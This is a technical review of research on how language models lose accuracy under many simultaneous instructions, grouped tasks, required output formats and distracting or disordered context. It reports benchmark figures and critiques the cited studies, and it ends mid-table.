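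Fifteen pairs are logically impossible. No response can be both under 50 words and over 150, and JSON is incompatible with nine of the other instructions, including several that require headings. Other pairs are possible but difficult. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could write exactly five bullet points or include an "Assumptions" section with at least two items, but it never did both in one response, even though it could have put two of the five bullets in that section.

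In the paper's main example, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions. It wrote valid JSON, stayed under 50 words, mentioned a year and used the word "therefore". It broke the other four, which asked for a "Summary:" line, a short title, an "Assumptions" heading and text entirely in lowercase. Anand and Chattaraj write that JSON made all four impossible, but their list of impossible pairs includes JSON with just two of them, the summary line and the heading. They class JSON with a short title as difficult, and JSON can be all lowercase. The lowercase rule does contradict the capital S in "Summary:", but JSON already rules out that line. By their list, a perfect model would have had to break two of the eight instructions, so only two of the four failures were unavoidable.

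The same list limits the possible scores for 20 instructions. A prompt with 20 instructions leaves out only two of the 22 in the pool, so it always contains contradictions. Across the possible combinations, even a perfect model must break between two and four instructions, which caps its follow rate at 80% to 90%, with an average of about 82%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this cap accounts for roughly 14 of the 36 points lost between one instruction and 20. The cap could be lower, because instructions that are compatible in pairs may be impossible to follow in larger groups. For example, a 50-word response has little room for four separate sections.

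Anand and Chattaraj report that about 12% of the possible pairs conflict, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. An ordinary confidence interval contains the estimate, so there is an error somewhere in these figures. The 12% matches the published count for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 26 conflicts among 216 pairs. The same calculation gives about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11% for GPT-5-mini. These counts are a better guide than the interval, although they depend on how strict a significance test the researchers use.

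The counts don't support the claim in the paper's summary that pairwise conflicts drive the decline in general, because GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicts and the largest fall. An appendix acknowledges this and attributes GPT-5-mini's decline to accumulation. The ranking of the models also depended on the task. With 20 instructions on coding problems, GPT-5-mini followed 44%, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and well above Gemini 2.5 Flash's 34%. The shape of the decline changed too. For two of the models, it was gentle at first and then steeper on advice, but closer to a straight line on code. The three shapes in IFScale are therefore unlikely to be fixed properties of the models.

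Vasileva argues more strongly for accumulation. Among 601 pairs of instructions, failures on one were only weakly correlated with failures on the other (an average correlation of 0.07), and only one pair had the negative correlation that a direct trade-off would produce. However, the program had already removed contradictory pairs. The correlation also can't detect an instruction that makes every other instruction slightly harder to follow. Something like this must have happened, because the average follow rate fell from about 71% with one instruction to 41% with eight. Independent failures explain why perfect responses are rarer than the follow rate suggests, but not why the follow rate itself falls.

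### Instruction capacity

Kutomanov argues that none of these tests measures a model's limit, because adding instructions also makes the task itself harder. All the instructions apply to the same text, so each one narrows the choices left for satisfying the others. Removing contradictions doesn't solve this, since two compatible instructions can still be harder to satisfy together than separately.

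His alternative is a task in which the rules can't affect each other, because no word appears in more than one rule. The model receives a meaningless stream of short nouns, ten to a line, with rules such as "lake → stone", and has to copy the text with every "lake" changed to "stone". Each place where a word should change counts as one trial. A program compares the copy with the correct answer line by line, so a missing word doesn't affect the score for later lines.

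Kutomanov then fits a curve to the results. If p(m) is the probability of a correct replacement when there are m rules, the instruction capacity at 95% is the value of m that solves

p(m) = 0.95

The full model also accounts for text length, the word's position, the rule's position in the list, and the share of words that need changing. Kutomanov estimates a capacity of 37 to 38 rules from 2,958 requests and 642,430 trials. The estimate drops to 18 or 19 when every word in the text has to change.

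This measures load more cleanly than a count of mixed instructions, but it covers only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Even for that model the capacity isn't fixed, since it halves when more of the text needs changing. A model with a capacity of 37 rules can also still make mistakes when applying them. If each rule applied once and errors were independent, 95% accuracy per rule would give a perfect copy only about 15% of the time.

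Kutomanov hopes such measurements can express the load of ordinary prompts in the same units. Nobody has yet shown that a rule about tone or length adds as much load as some fixed number of word swaps. The gap between 5,000 required words and seven mixed instructions for GPT-5.5 suggests that any conversion would vary enormously with the kind of instruction.

### Competing objectives

Extra instructions can also make a model do worse at the main task, but they don't always. In StyleMBPP, the share of programs that passed their tests stayed fairly stable as the number of style rules grew. Most reports in IFScale also remained coherent. The exceptions came from o3 and o4-mini, which kept their reports short. With 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a required one.

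Requirements about form can do much more damage when the main task needs careful reasoning. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Mittal in which one such requirement cut a model's accuracy on school math problems from 93% to 27%. But limits on length can improve accuracy. Anand and Chattaraj cite work by Hakim in which such limits helped strong models by stopping them from over-elaborating.

In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) studied a prompt with several equally important goals. A small model, Qwen3-8B, graded news summaries for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. A larger model repeatedly rewrote the grading instructions to bring these grades closer to human ones. The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

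The average correlation was 0.305 when each criterion had its own specially written prompt. It fell to 0.220 when the researchers put the best instructions for all four criteria into one prompt. That is lower than the 0.284 from the plain starting prompt, which only asked for ratings from 1 to 5. The correlation for consistency fell from 0.363 to 0.105, but the correlation for relevance rose from 0.168 to 0.257.

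Correlations fell when four sets of detailed instructions shared a prompt, but the number of criteria doesn't seem to have been the cause. With the plain instructions, grading all four criteria together gave correlations of 0.28 to 0.29, slightly better than the 0.27 from grading them separately. Some of the drop from 0.305 may be chance, because the researchers chose the best instructions using the same summaries on which they reported the scores. That selection should have helped the combined prompt too, so it doesn't explain why the combined prompt did worse than the plain one.

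Darshan and Divekar also found that suggestions for improving the prompt became vaguer when one model had to cover all four criteria at once. Another model rated how closely the suggestions focused on a single criterion, and the average fell from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10. Some fall was almost inevitable, since advice about four criteria can't be entirely about one. It is more telling that in six of ten optimization set-ups, the rewritten prompts never beat the plain one.

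### The cost of a required format

Developers often need answers in JSON or another strict format that software can read. In principle, this should change only how the answer looks. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested this on math, science and logic problems with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. They compared each result with the same model's free-form answers, with any separate reasoning stage turned off.

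When the prompt only asked for a format, average accuracy fell by 1 to 7 points in the six open models. Among four models available through commercial services, GPT-5 nano lost 5 points, but three newer ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5, did slightly better than with free-form answers. Writing suffered as well as reasoning. In five models, asking for LaTeX lowered ratings of writing quality by 5 to 16 points. Removing the LaTeX markup before grading made little difference, so the prose itself was probably worse.

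Many services also enforce a format by blocking any token that would break it. Lee and colleagues conclude that asking for the format causes most of the loss in open models and that enforcing it adds only a little. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) instead reports a larger loss from enforcement. In its tests, asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, whereas enforcing it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 25.3 points.

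The choice of models explains much of this disagreement. Enforcement lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only 1.2 points in that test, which is consistent with the drop of roughly 2 points found by Lee and colleagues, who didn't test Llama 3.1 8B. They also found a severe drop with GPT-5.4 nano, whose score rose 2.5 points on average when the prompt included a format instruction but fell 15.9 when the service enforced a format, with a 59-point drop on math problems in XML.

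Enforcing an output format can reduce accuracy especially sharply when the model cannot work out the answer first. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on hard math problems, where its accuracy was about 60% when it could reason freely. A setting that required only valid JSON lowered accuracy by 9 points, which could be chance, and detailed instructions for a JSON answer lowered it by 26. Accuracy fell to 10% when the model could reply only by filling in the fields of a software command. In that setting, the model submitted its answer without writing out any reasoning first.

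## Several tasks in one prompt

A composition is a prompt that joins several independent tasks. In principle, a model could answer each task as if it had arrived alone, whereas instructions about a single answer can interfere with each other because they all apply to the same text. People write compositions when they paste in a whole worksheet. Developers also group questions to save money, since the model then reads the shared instructions once per group instead of once per question.

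### Joining tasks the model can already solve

*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* tests each model only on tasks it has already solved alone, in three out of three attempts. The researchers join 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these tasks from the same dataset, ask the model to answer them in order, and score each task separately:

change for task i = accuracy on i among k tasks − accuracy on i alone

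The solo accuracy comes from fresh runs, so tasks that passed the filter by luck don't create a false loss.

Scoring each task separately also keeps accumulated errors out of the result. Like the follow rate for instructions, accuracy on each task should stay the same as more tasks are added, unless the tasks affect one another. If accuracy falls by more than chance would explain, combining the tasks must have caused the drop.

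Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave 16 models up to 2,000 easy items, such as film reviews, and asked for one combined answer, such as the number of positive reviews. All the models had handled every item correctly on its own, but with 1,000 items or more, none gave the right combined answer more than 40% of the time. Occasional errors on single items could add up to cause this drop on their own, because a model that is right about 99.9% of items gets 1,000 in a row right only 37% of the time. The results suggest that the number of items matters more than the amount of text, since filler that more than doubled the length of each item made little difference.

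### Size of the loss

Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points when a prompt contained ten preselected GPQA Diamond questions. Three small models that DeepSeek trained on its R1 model's reasoning lost the most, and the Qwen3 models lost somewhat less.

The paper also reports scores for random groups of six drawn from all GPQA questions, including ones the models often miss. The last column gives the change in output per question, and most of that output is reasoning.

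| Model | Alone | In groups of six | Change in points | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5% | 88.7% | −0.9 | −18% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 83.2% | 79.2% | −4.0 | −36% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.7% | 53.4% | −5.3 | −67% |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.5% | 51.8% | −9.7 | −67% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 66.7% | 56.4% | −10.3 | −68% |
| R1 Qwen3 8B | 60.8% | 48.1% | −12.6 | −74% |
| R1 Llama 8B | 47.7% | 32.1% | −15.6 | −76% |
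| R1 Qwen 7B | 49.1% | 23.6% | −25.5 | −80% |

Opus 5's loss is much smaller here than on the preselected questions. The groups are smaller, and the full set includes questions that Opus 5 usually gets wrong, where its score has room to rise. A change of 0.9 points on 196 questions could also easily be due to chance, so the main evidence that composition harms the strongest model in the study is the 7-point figure.

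Average scores did not fall on two datasets: OneWordQA, which asks for simple facts such as capital cities, and StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that need a little common sense. In random groups of six, they rose by about two points on each. The OneWordQA average leaves out R1 Qwen3 8B, which fell from 81.5% to 28.6% because it often broke the required answer format. Format errors and full context windows were otherwise rare, except on AIME, a set of hard competition math problems, where models often left some tasks unanswered.

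Other large models can lose accuracy with just two problems in a prompt. When Rodionov and colleagues paired olympiad math problems, all five models they tested lost between 10 and 20 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash Preview fell from 82.8% to 67.0%, but it lost almost nothing when the other problem came in an earlier turn.

### How reasoning shrinks

*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* proposes that models give each task too little reasoning when several share a prompt. To measure this, the researchers labelled the tasks Q01, Q02 and so on, told the model to name a task whenever it turned to it, and counted the reasoning tokens after each label. If T(k) is the number of tokens a task gets among k tasks, then approximately

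T(k) / T(1) = k^m

The median slope m across the open models and datasets was −0.54. With ten tasks, the ratio is 10 to the power −0.54, or 0.288, so a task that used 5,000 reasoning tokens on its own would get about 1,440. The slope varies a lot between models. Qwen3.8 27B had a median of −0.15, which would leave the same task about 3,540 tokens.

The paper calls this an implicit thinking budget, but the total grows with the number of tasks. If a fixed total were shared equally, m would be −1, and a task that gets 5,000 tokens alone would get 500 as one of ten. With m = −0.54, the ten tasks get 14,400 tokens in total, nearly three times what one gets alone.

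Long and short tasks lose roughly the same share of their reasoning, but some need a larger share than others to succeed. Suppose one task uses 5,000 tokens alone and needs at least 2,500, while another uses 500 and needs 100. In a group of three, they get about 2,760 and 276, and the model still solves both. In a group of six, they get 1,900 and 190, and the first task fails. The researchers call such tasks fragile. Consistent with this, accuracy usually fell much more on the fifth of tasks with the longest solo reasoning than on the fifth with the shortest.

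A model tends to do worse on the same tasks regardless of how many are grouped in one prompt. After a correction for noise, the losses on individual tasks at different group sizes had a correlation of 0.81 within a model, but only 0.24 between models. Grouping may therefore reduce one model's performance on a task without affecting another's.

Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ConPress*, independently found the same shortening but explain it differently. They placed a second question after a math problem and measured the reasoning on the math problem. When the second question was "1+1=?", R1 Qwen 7B cut that reasoning by 43% and Qwen3 4B Thinking by 49%. A hard second question had about the same effect, with cuts of 49% and 46% respectively. If the models had divided their effort according to need, "1+1=?" would have taken almost none of it from the math problem. Deng and colleagues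 conclude that the presence of several questions is enough to make a model reason more concisely.

Their figures also suggest that the power law misses a sharp initial drop. With m = −0.54, it predicts a 31% cut in reasoning for two questions, but the two models cut theirs by about half. For eight questions it predicts 67%, close to the measured 67% and 63%. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* tested no groups of fewer than three questions, so it could easily have missed the drop.

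### Whether shorter reasoning causes the errors

To test the proposed cause, the fragility researchers ran each task alone with a limit on reasoning tokens, equal to the number it had received in a group plus its share of the overhead. When the model reached the limit, they cut off its reasoning and made it answer. Accuracy fell even further than it had in the group, and again fell most on tasks that had needed long reasoning when run alone without a limit.

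This shows that too little reasoning can produce the same pattern of failures even when the prompt contains no other task. It doesn't show how much of the original loss this caused. Stopping a model partway through its reasoning is harsher than letting it plan a shorter solution, and the forced limit caused a larger loss than the original one, so the result doesn't rule out other causes. A more direct test would keep the tasks together and restore the normal amount of reasoning.

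Rodionov and colleagues ran a test close to that one, using irrelevant text instead of other tasks. A long extract from Shakespeare lowered Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on olympiad problems from 72.7% to 67.0%. When they made the model recheck its finished reasoning, accuracy rose to 68.3% with the extract left in and 71.8% with it removed. Surrounding text may therefore make the checking worse as well as shorter, although the model also checked for longer without the extract.

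The budget explanation fits some losses badly. R1 Qwen 7B's accuracy fell 23 points when it answered MATH-500 problems in groups of six, but its reasoning per task hardly shrank as the groups grew (m = −0.04). Deng and colleagues later trained the same model on its own short, correct solutions. When it then answered MATH-500 problems one at a time, its output was 45% shorter and its accuracy rose from 91.6% to 92.4%. The training probably taught it which steps to skip, but the result shows that shorter reasoning need not lower accuracy by 23 points.

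Reduced reasoning alone also doesn't easily explain the results for gpt-oss-120b. In tests by Rodionov and colleagues, the model reasoned 31% less on paired GPQA questions and its accuracy fell by 14 points. When the other question came in an earlier turn, it reasoned 58% less but its accuracy fell by only 6 points. On paired programming problems, it scored 51% on the first and 86% on the second, compared with 89% when given one problem alone. A general shortage of reasoning would probably have lowered both scores substantially, so the model may have left out or misplaced some of its answers.

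Training also affects how much accuracy a model loses when its reasoning gets shorter by a given amount. The fragility researchers tested OLMo 3 7B at three stages of its training and found that its reasoning shrank at similar rates in all three, but the final version, which had been trained on problems with checkable answers, lost substantially less accuracy than the earlier two. Shorter reasoning probably explains a good part of the loss on hard tasks, but nobody has measured how much.

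### Skipped questions and early overspending

*REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test of the same kind, run on 34 models. It joins consecutive questions from seven existing benchmarks so that each question appears once in every position. It doesn't filter out questions that a model fails alone, so accuracy on some questions has little room to fall. This doesn't create a false loss, because *REST* also compares each question asked alone with the same question asked alongside others.

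The table shows accuracy in percent for questions posed alone and in groups. The group results are averaged over several group sizes (3 to 12 questions for GSM8K, 3 to 9 for MATH-500 and 2 to 5 for AIME 2024).

| Model | GSM8K (school math) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.2 → 96.2 | 97.0 → 92.1 | 81.7 → 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 93.7 → 93.1 | 90.0 → 82.4 | 73.3 → 49.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 89.2 → 91.3 | 97.2 → 69.9 | 76.7 → 26.6 |
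| R1 Qwen 32B | 95.5 → 95.5 | 94.6 → 89.0 | 72.9 → 52.5 |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 89.5 → 89.1 | 93.0 → 66.8 | 54.2 → 16.5 |

The losses again grow with task difficulty. R1 Qwen 7B's result on MATH-500 closely matches the one in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, where the model's score fell from 93.0% to 69.8%.

Pan and colleagues explain the failures differently. The models they tested often reasoned too long about the first question and too little about the rest. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1 failed mainly by skipping questions or reasoning incorrectly, while a weaker 7B model often repeated itself endlessly or ran out of output space. Earlier questions scored higher than later ones, and models did better when the easy questions came first. Training a model to reason concisely also helped. L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max, which was trained this way, and R1 Qwen 1.5B both solved 83.4% of MATH-500 when given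 one problem at a time. When the problems were grouped, L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max fell to 73.2% and R1 Qwen 1.5B to 42.5%.

This looks quite different from the even shrinkage in the fragility experiments, where position had only a weak effect. The choice of model explains some of the difference. In groups of 20 MATH-500 problems, most of the models from the fragility experiments also reasoned less on later tasks and lost more accuracy on them, while Qwen3.8 27B treated every position alike.

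A stated token limit makes the imbalance worse. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 math problems, with a single token budget for the whole exam and points shown for each problem. The models mostly worked through the problems in order and largely ignored the points. With 20 problems, the effort a problem received had a correlation of −0.48 with its position and only 0.11 with its points. The five open models that the researchers ran themselves seriously attempted about 8 of the 20 problems on average. When asked to plan their effort, the models spread it over more problems but didn't direct it to the problems worth more points.

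### A study that found gains

Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Constraint*, reached the opposite conclusion about accuracy. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 up to 15 questions at a time from 13 benchmarks. Reasoning per question fell by 76%, and average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%.

One reason is that an answer counted as wrong if the model ran out of tokens before giving it. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 worked out the last letters of five names correctly, then generated thousands of tokens questioning its work until the request timed out. When given a group of similar questions, it answered directly. The questions in each group came from one benchmark, so the model could also copy a method or format from its earlier answers.

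These effects are plausible on easy tasks, and they agree with the small gains on OneWordQA and StrategyQA. The gains on hard tasks are less convincing. On 100 GPQA questions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 80% when questions were asked one at a time to 91% in groups of 15. Pan and colleagues saw it fall from 70.2% to 64.6% in groups of two to five. The published table also lists DeepSeek-R1 at 42% on MATH-500 questions asked one at a time, where Pan and colleagues measured 97%, so at least some of the table's entries are probably mislabelled.

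### Grouping tasks by fragility

If robust tasks can spare some reasoning and fragile ones can't, a developer can put the robust tasks in large groups and pose the fragile ones alone. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* chooses a group size for each task by maximizing

expected change in accuracy + λ × share of tokens saved

The weight λ sets how much accuracy a token saving is worth. If λ is 0.05 and a group of six tasks saves 60% of the tokens, the saving is worth 0.03, or 3 points of accuracy. A task that loses 2 points in such a group can therefore join one, while a task that loses 10 points is better run alone. The researchers choose λ to keep the expected average loss within about half a point, then pack the tasks so that none is in a group larger than its limit.

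The table compares three ways of grouping tasks against posing each task alone. Each cell gives the average change in accuracy, in points, and the change in tokens.

| Dataset | Random groups of six | Grouped by measured fragility | Grouped by predicted fragility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | −10.5, −61% | +0.2, −33% | −0.5, −9% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | −7.5, −68% | −0.2, −52% | −0.1, −6% |
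| MATH-500 | −5.7, −42% | −0.2, −10% | −0.2, −4% |
| Integrals | −2.5, −61% | −0.3, −15% | −0.3, −38% |
| GSM8K | −2.3, −57% | −0.4, −51% | −0.1, −20% |
| OneWordQA | +1.9, −63% | +1.8, −74% | +2.1, −74% |
| StrategyQA | +2.4, −68% | +3.1, −68% | +2.3, −65% |

Grouping tasks by measured fragility gives an average saving of 43% and raises accuracy by 0.6 points. Much of both gains comes from OneWordQA and StrategyQA, where random groups work just as well. On the other five datasets, the saving is 32% and accuracy is almost unchanged. The table omits AIME, where nearly every task was too fragile to group.

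Measuring fragility also takes many runs. For the open models, the researchers ran each task ten times alone and ten times at every group size, so finding the cheapest way to ask one question took up to 50 attempts. The measured version therefore shows what is possible if the fragile tasks are already known. It could be worthwhile for a task that a company runs thousands of times, but not for a new question.

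For new questions, the researchers trained a simple predictor for each model to estimate fragility from the task's text. Accuracy held up well, but the average saving fell to 31%, and to 16% without the two easy datasets. The predictor did badly with Claude Opus 5 on GPQA, where it had fewer trials to learn from, saving 0.5% of tokens and losing 2.0 points. Random groups of six did better there, saving 18% and losing 0.9 points.

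A cruder option is to keep every group small. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) found that accuracy stayed nearly stable in groups of fewer than 8 school math problems from GSM8K or fewer than 16 news articles to classify, then fell sharply as the groups grew. But these limits don't carry over to olympiad problems, where even two at a time can be too many.

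## Irrelevant, similar and disordered information

Distractors are text in the context that the model doesn't need for its answer, such as contract clauses unrelated to the question or a search result about the wrong person. They make up much of the text in real prompts.

Early tests added distractors to school math problems. In 2023, Shi and colleagues introduced GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant context. According to *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), this context could reduce accuracy substantially. GSM-NoOp, which Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds statements that sound relevant but don't change the answer. Last year's ticket price would be such a statement in the museum problem.

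### Five ways to burden a prompt

CogLoadBench compares distractors with other kinds of awkward presentation by changing one feature of a prompt at a time. Each prompt contains a target problem among several others of the same type, and ends with the target question repeated and an instruction to answer only that one. Gupta and colleagues wrote 200 problems for each comparison.

The problems are of three types. In contextual reasoning, the model follows a five-step chain of invented names to find its start. In math, it keeps a running total of objects. In analogies, it is given pairs of related words with codes, such as "nevada: ho" and "las vegas: !ho", infers the rule (put an exclamation mark in front) and applies it to a new pair.

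The table shows average accuracy, in percent, before and after each change. The five open models have between 4 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

| Change | Math | Contextual reasoning | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 49 distractors (19 for analogies) | 89.3 → 75.3 | 93.3 → 78.6 | 75.5 → 38.3 |
| Making the distractors more similar to the target | 87.8 → 79.7 | 93.8 → 97.8 | 52.3 → 21.0 |
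| Adding a secondary task (counting a word) | 88.3 → 82.2 | 97.2 → 94.8 | 45.0 → 40.8 |
| Shuffling statements within each problem | 89.5 → 76.3 | 97.9 → 95.4 | 49.7 → 29.0 |
| Shuffling statements across problems | 89.5 → 55.1 | 97.9 → 83.7 | 49.7 → 18.5 |
| Leaving one detail to be inferred | 88.9 → 81.0 | 91.3 → 54.4 | 48.6 → 37.3 |

A moderate amount of irrelevant text did little harm outside the analogies. With nine distractors, accuracy fell by 1.5 points in math and rose by 0.5 in contextual reasoning. The secondary tasks were remembering three words, counting how often "the" appears, and multiplying 34 by 26. None lowered accuracy by more than 6.5 points in any family.

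The models had to reply in JSON, with only a brief explanation before the answer. This left them little room to sort out a messy prompt, so the answers of models that reason at length might degrade less.

### Why similar material does more harm

As a model writes, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that controls how much the token influences the next one. The weights add up to 1. If the token that holds the evidence has a score s and the other tokens have scores s_j, then

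weight on the evidence = e^s / (e^s + Σ_j e^(s_j))

If the evidence scores 5 and each of a thousand filler tokens scores −5, the evidence gets 96% of the weight. Increasing the filler to ten thousand tokens would lower that share to 69%, but adding one rival token that also scores 5 to the original thousand would lower it to 49%.

This is a simplification, since a model calculates many sets of weights at once, but it fits the pattern in CogLoadBench. In math, a similar distractor has the same topic as the target but a different series of operations. In one example, the target is about Julia's scones and the distractor about Julia's cookies, so a number from the wrong problem fits easily into the calculation. In contextual reasoning, the names in the question belong to only one chain, and similar distractors did no harm. In analogies, every distractor shows a rule that the model could apply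 by mistake.

However, the 31-point loss on analogies may exaggerate the effect. The published template doesn't label which examples go with the question. The topic seems to be the only clue, and similar distractors share the target's topic, so the prompt may not determine which rule is correct. A model that picked one of the three possible rules at random would score 33%. The models scored 21%, probably because most of the examples in the prompt followed a wrong rule.

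### A scrambled chain

In one scrambled example, the lines of two chains appear in this order:

- 1.2: Nogu → Yomubu
- 2.4: Fozeti → Cixeda
- 1.5: Tisape → Reba
- 2.1: Wesalu → Wigaha
- 1.1: Lutu → Nogu
- 2.5: Cixeda → Sexefe
- 1.3: Yomubu → Rodipu
- 2.2: Wigaha → Huna
- 1.4: Rodipu → Tisape
- 2.3: Huna → Fozeti

The task is to find the start of the chain that ends in Sexefe. Sexefe comes from Cixeda, Cixeda from Fozeti, Fozeti from Huna, Huna from Wigaha, and Wigaha from Wesalu. No line gives a source for Wesalu, so Wesalu is the answer. Each name leads to the next line wherever it is, which may be why scrambling lowered scores by only 14.2 points in this family.

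Models follow a chain of names less reliably when they have to infer one of them. The researchers replaced one intermediate name with "the latter", so a line might give only "the latter" as the source of Tisape. A model searching for that source then has to go back to the previous line to find out what "the latter" means. Accuracy fell by 36.9 points, although most people would barely notice the change.

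Math shows the opposite pattern, perhaps because its statements don't lead to one another. In one problem, Julia owns 276 tarts, hands out 4 sets of 11, gets 19 back and loses 10, which leaves 276 − 44 + 19 − 10 = 241. The order of the additions and subtractions doesn't matter, but the model has to find every statement about Julia's tarts and no others. Mixing a problem's statements with those of other problems lowered the score by 34.4 points, even though numbered labels like the ones above still identified each problem's lines.

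Some of that loss may come from a change in meaning, since "Julia owns 276 tarts" sounds like the final count if it comes last. Shuffling the lines within each problem, without mixing lines from different problems, alone lowered the score by 13.2 points.

### The Extraneous Load Score

Gupta and colleagues also tried to detect a burdensome presentation before the model answers. Their Extraneous Load Score uses the model's activations as it reads the prompt. It summarizes them in 30 features that describe how large the activations are, how widely they are spread, how much they change between layers of the network, and how closely those for the context match those for the question. A small neural network f turns the features φ(x) of a prompt x into a score between 0 and 1:

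score(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(φ(x))))

The researchers train a separate scoring network for each language model on matched pairs of prompts, labelling the plainer prompt in each pair 0 and the more burdened one 1. Training moves the scores toward these labels without using the language model's answers.

The test on new problems measured how often a burdened prompt scores higher than a plain one. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. The result was between 0.998 and 1 for extra distractors, secondary tasks and scrambled order, 0.924 for similar distractors, and 0.705 for inferred details. Some of these are easy to detect, such as extra distractors, which prompt length alone identifies perfectly. Length doesn't help detect similar distractors, so the 0.924 is more impressive.

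Detecting a burden doesn't by itself predict an error. The score detects secondary tasks almost perfectly, although they reduce accuracy only slightly, and it is worst at detecting inferred details, which reduced accuracy the most in contextual reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B's math accuracy was 14.5 points higher when it also had to remember three words. The score is also designed to exclude most of the task's difficulty. Making the analogies harder lowered accuracy by 56.6 points but barely changed the score.

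Another version of the score predicts how much each presentation lowers accuracy on average. It ranked pairs of presentations correctly 86.8% of the time, compared with 70.6% for the original score. However, every prompt with the same presentation has the same target value, so this version can succeed by recognizing the presentation. It doesn't show which individual prompts a model will get wrong.

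The score may not measure a general state of overload either. When the researchers left secondary tasks out of the training data, the score detected them no better than guessing (0.458). Adding four pairs of examples raised this to 0.971, which suggests that the score detects the particular kinds of prompt included in its training data.

### Separating length from distraction

Adding distractors usually makes a prompt longer, so a drop in scores could come from either the length or the content. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) separated the two by keeping the length fixed and changing the filler. Each prompt contained a passage with the answer. The rest was a few simple sentences repeated, random Wikipedia passages, or Wikipedia passages on a related topic that didn't contain the answer. The table averages the published scores of Llama 3.1 8B over four sets of questions.

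| Filler | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentences | 92.1% | 89.5% | 86.3% |
| Random passages | 90.5% | 85.1% | 79.4% |
| Related passages | 82.1% | 76.3% | 65.6% |

Related passages lowered accuracy most at every prompt length. Accuracy was 10 points lower with them than with repeated sentences at 4,000 tokens, and 21 points lower at 128,000. Even with repeated sentences, accuracy fell by 6 points between the shortest and longest prompts. Most of that drop came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

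A small share of related passages caused most of the drop in the average. At 128,000 tokens, replacing a tenth of the repeated sentences with related passages lowered the average from 86.3% to 70.5%, and replacing the rest lowered it only to 65.6%. The attention formula helps explain this. Gao and colleagues estimate from Llama's measured attention scores that a token in a related passage competes about 340 times as strongly as a filler token. Related passages that make up a tenth of the filler would account for about 97% of the competition. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) found a similar early plateau with irrelevant text, where the first 50 or so tokens caused nearly all of the drop in the correct answer's score.

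Gao and colleagues conclude that filtering out related passages helps mainly because it shortens the prompt, unless it removes nearly all of them. Their tables suggest that the content of the remaining text also matters. Llama averaged about 76% with 32,000 tokens of related passages and little else. It averaged 69.5% with a similar amount of related text plus about 100,000 tokens of repeated sentences, and 64.5% when random passages replaced the repeated sentences. Length therefore seems to explain a little over half of the total drop, and the content of the random passages the rest.

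*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* reports a much sharper contrast, but its test is less relevant to ordinary distractors. The model has to recall a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, a small Qwen model was right at least 96% of the time. With statements in the same format, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Nearly all of this drop came from statements that gave the river a different code. Nothing in the prompt shows which code is correct, so a person would have to guess too. In shorter prompts without such contradictions, the five models tested were right 97% to 100% of the time.

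The same problem affects *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026). Accuracy fell from 100% to 67% with one contradictory statement and to 33% with two, close to the 50% and 33% expected from guessing. Statements about a "backup code" did not reduce accuracy. These experiments mostly measure the effect of contradictions, a real problem when a prompt includes both old and new versions of a document.

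Length has a clearer effect on some reasoning tasks, at least in small models. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, models had to add three numbers from a list of 50. With 30,000 tokens of blank space before the question, Llama 3.1 8B lost about half its accuracy, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every sum right. Shorter padding is less of a problem. In *QMFOL* (2026), 600 tokens of placeholder text lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on logic problems by one point.

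### Newer models and realistic documents

Gupta and colleagues also tested larger models on CUAD, a set of questions about legal contracts. The model has to extract the right text from a passage of about 100 words and is scored on word overlap with the correct answer. When the researchers added 49 random passages from other contracts, GPT-5's score fell from 68.5 to 40.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 78.0 to 53.6. With more similar passages, the scores fell further, to 29.1 and 40.5. The prompts contained only about 5,000 words, so extreme length can't explain losses this large. Ambiguity might explain some of them, because a passage from another contract could contain a clause that also fits the question. The researchers describe a filter against this for the similar passages but not for the random ones.

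A test with whole documents found much smaller effects. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, asked 270 questions about long reports, papers and manuals, and added either similar documents or random ones of about the same length. They checked that the similar documents didn't contain the answer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Source document alone | With four random documents | With four similar documents |
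|---|---|---|---|
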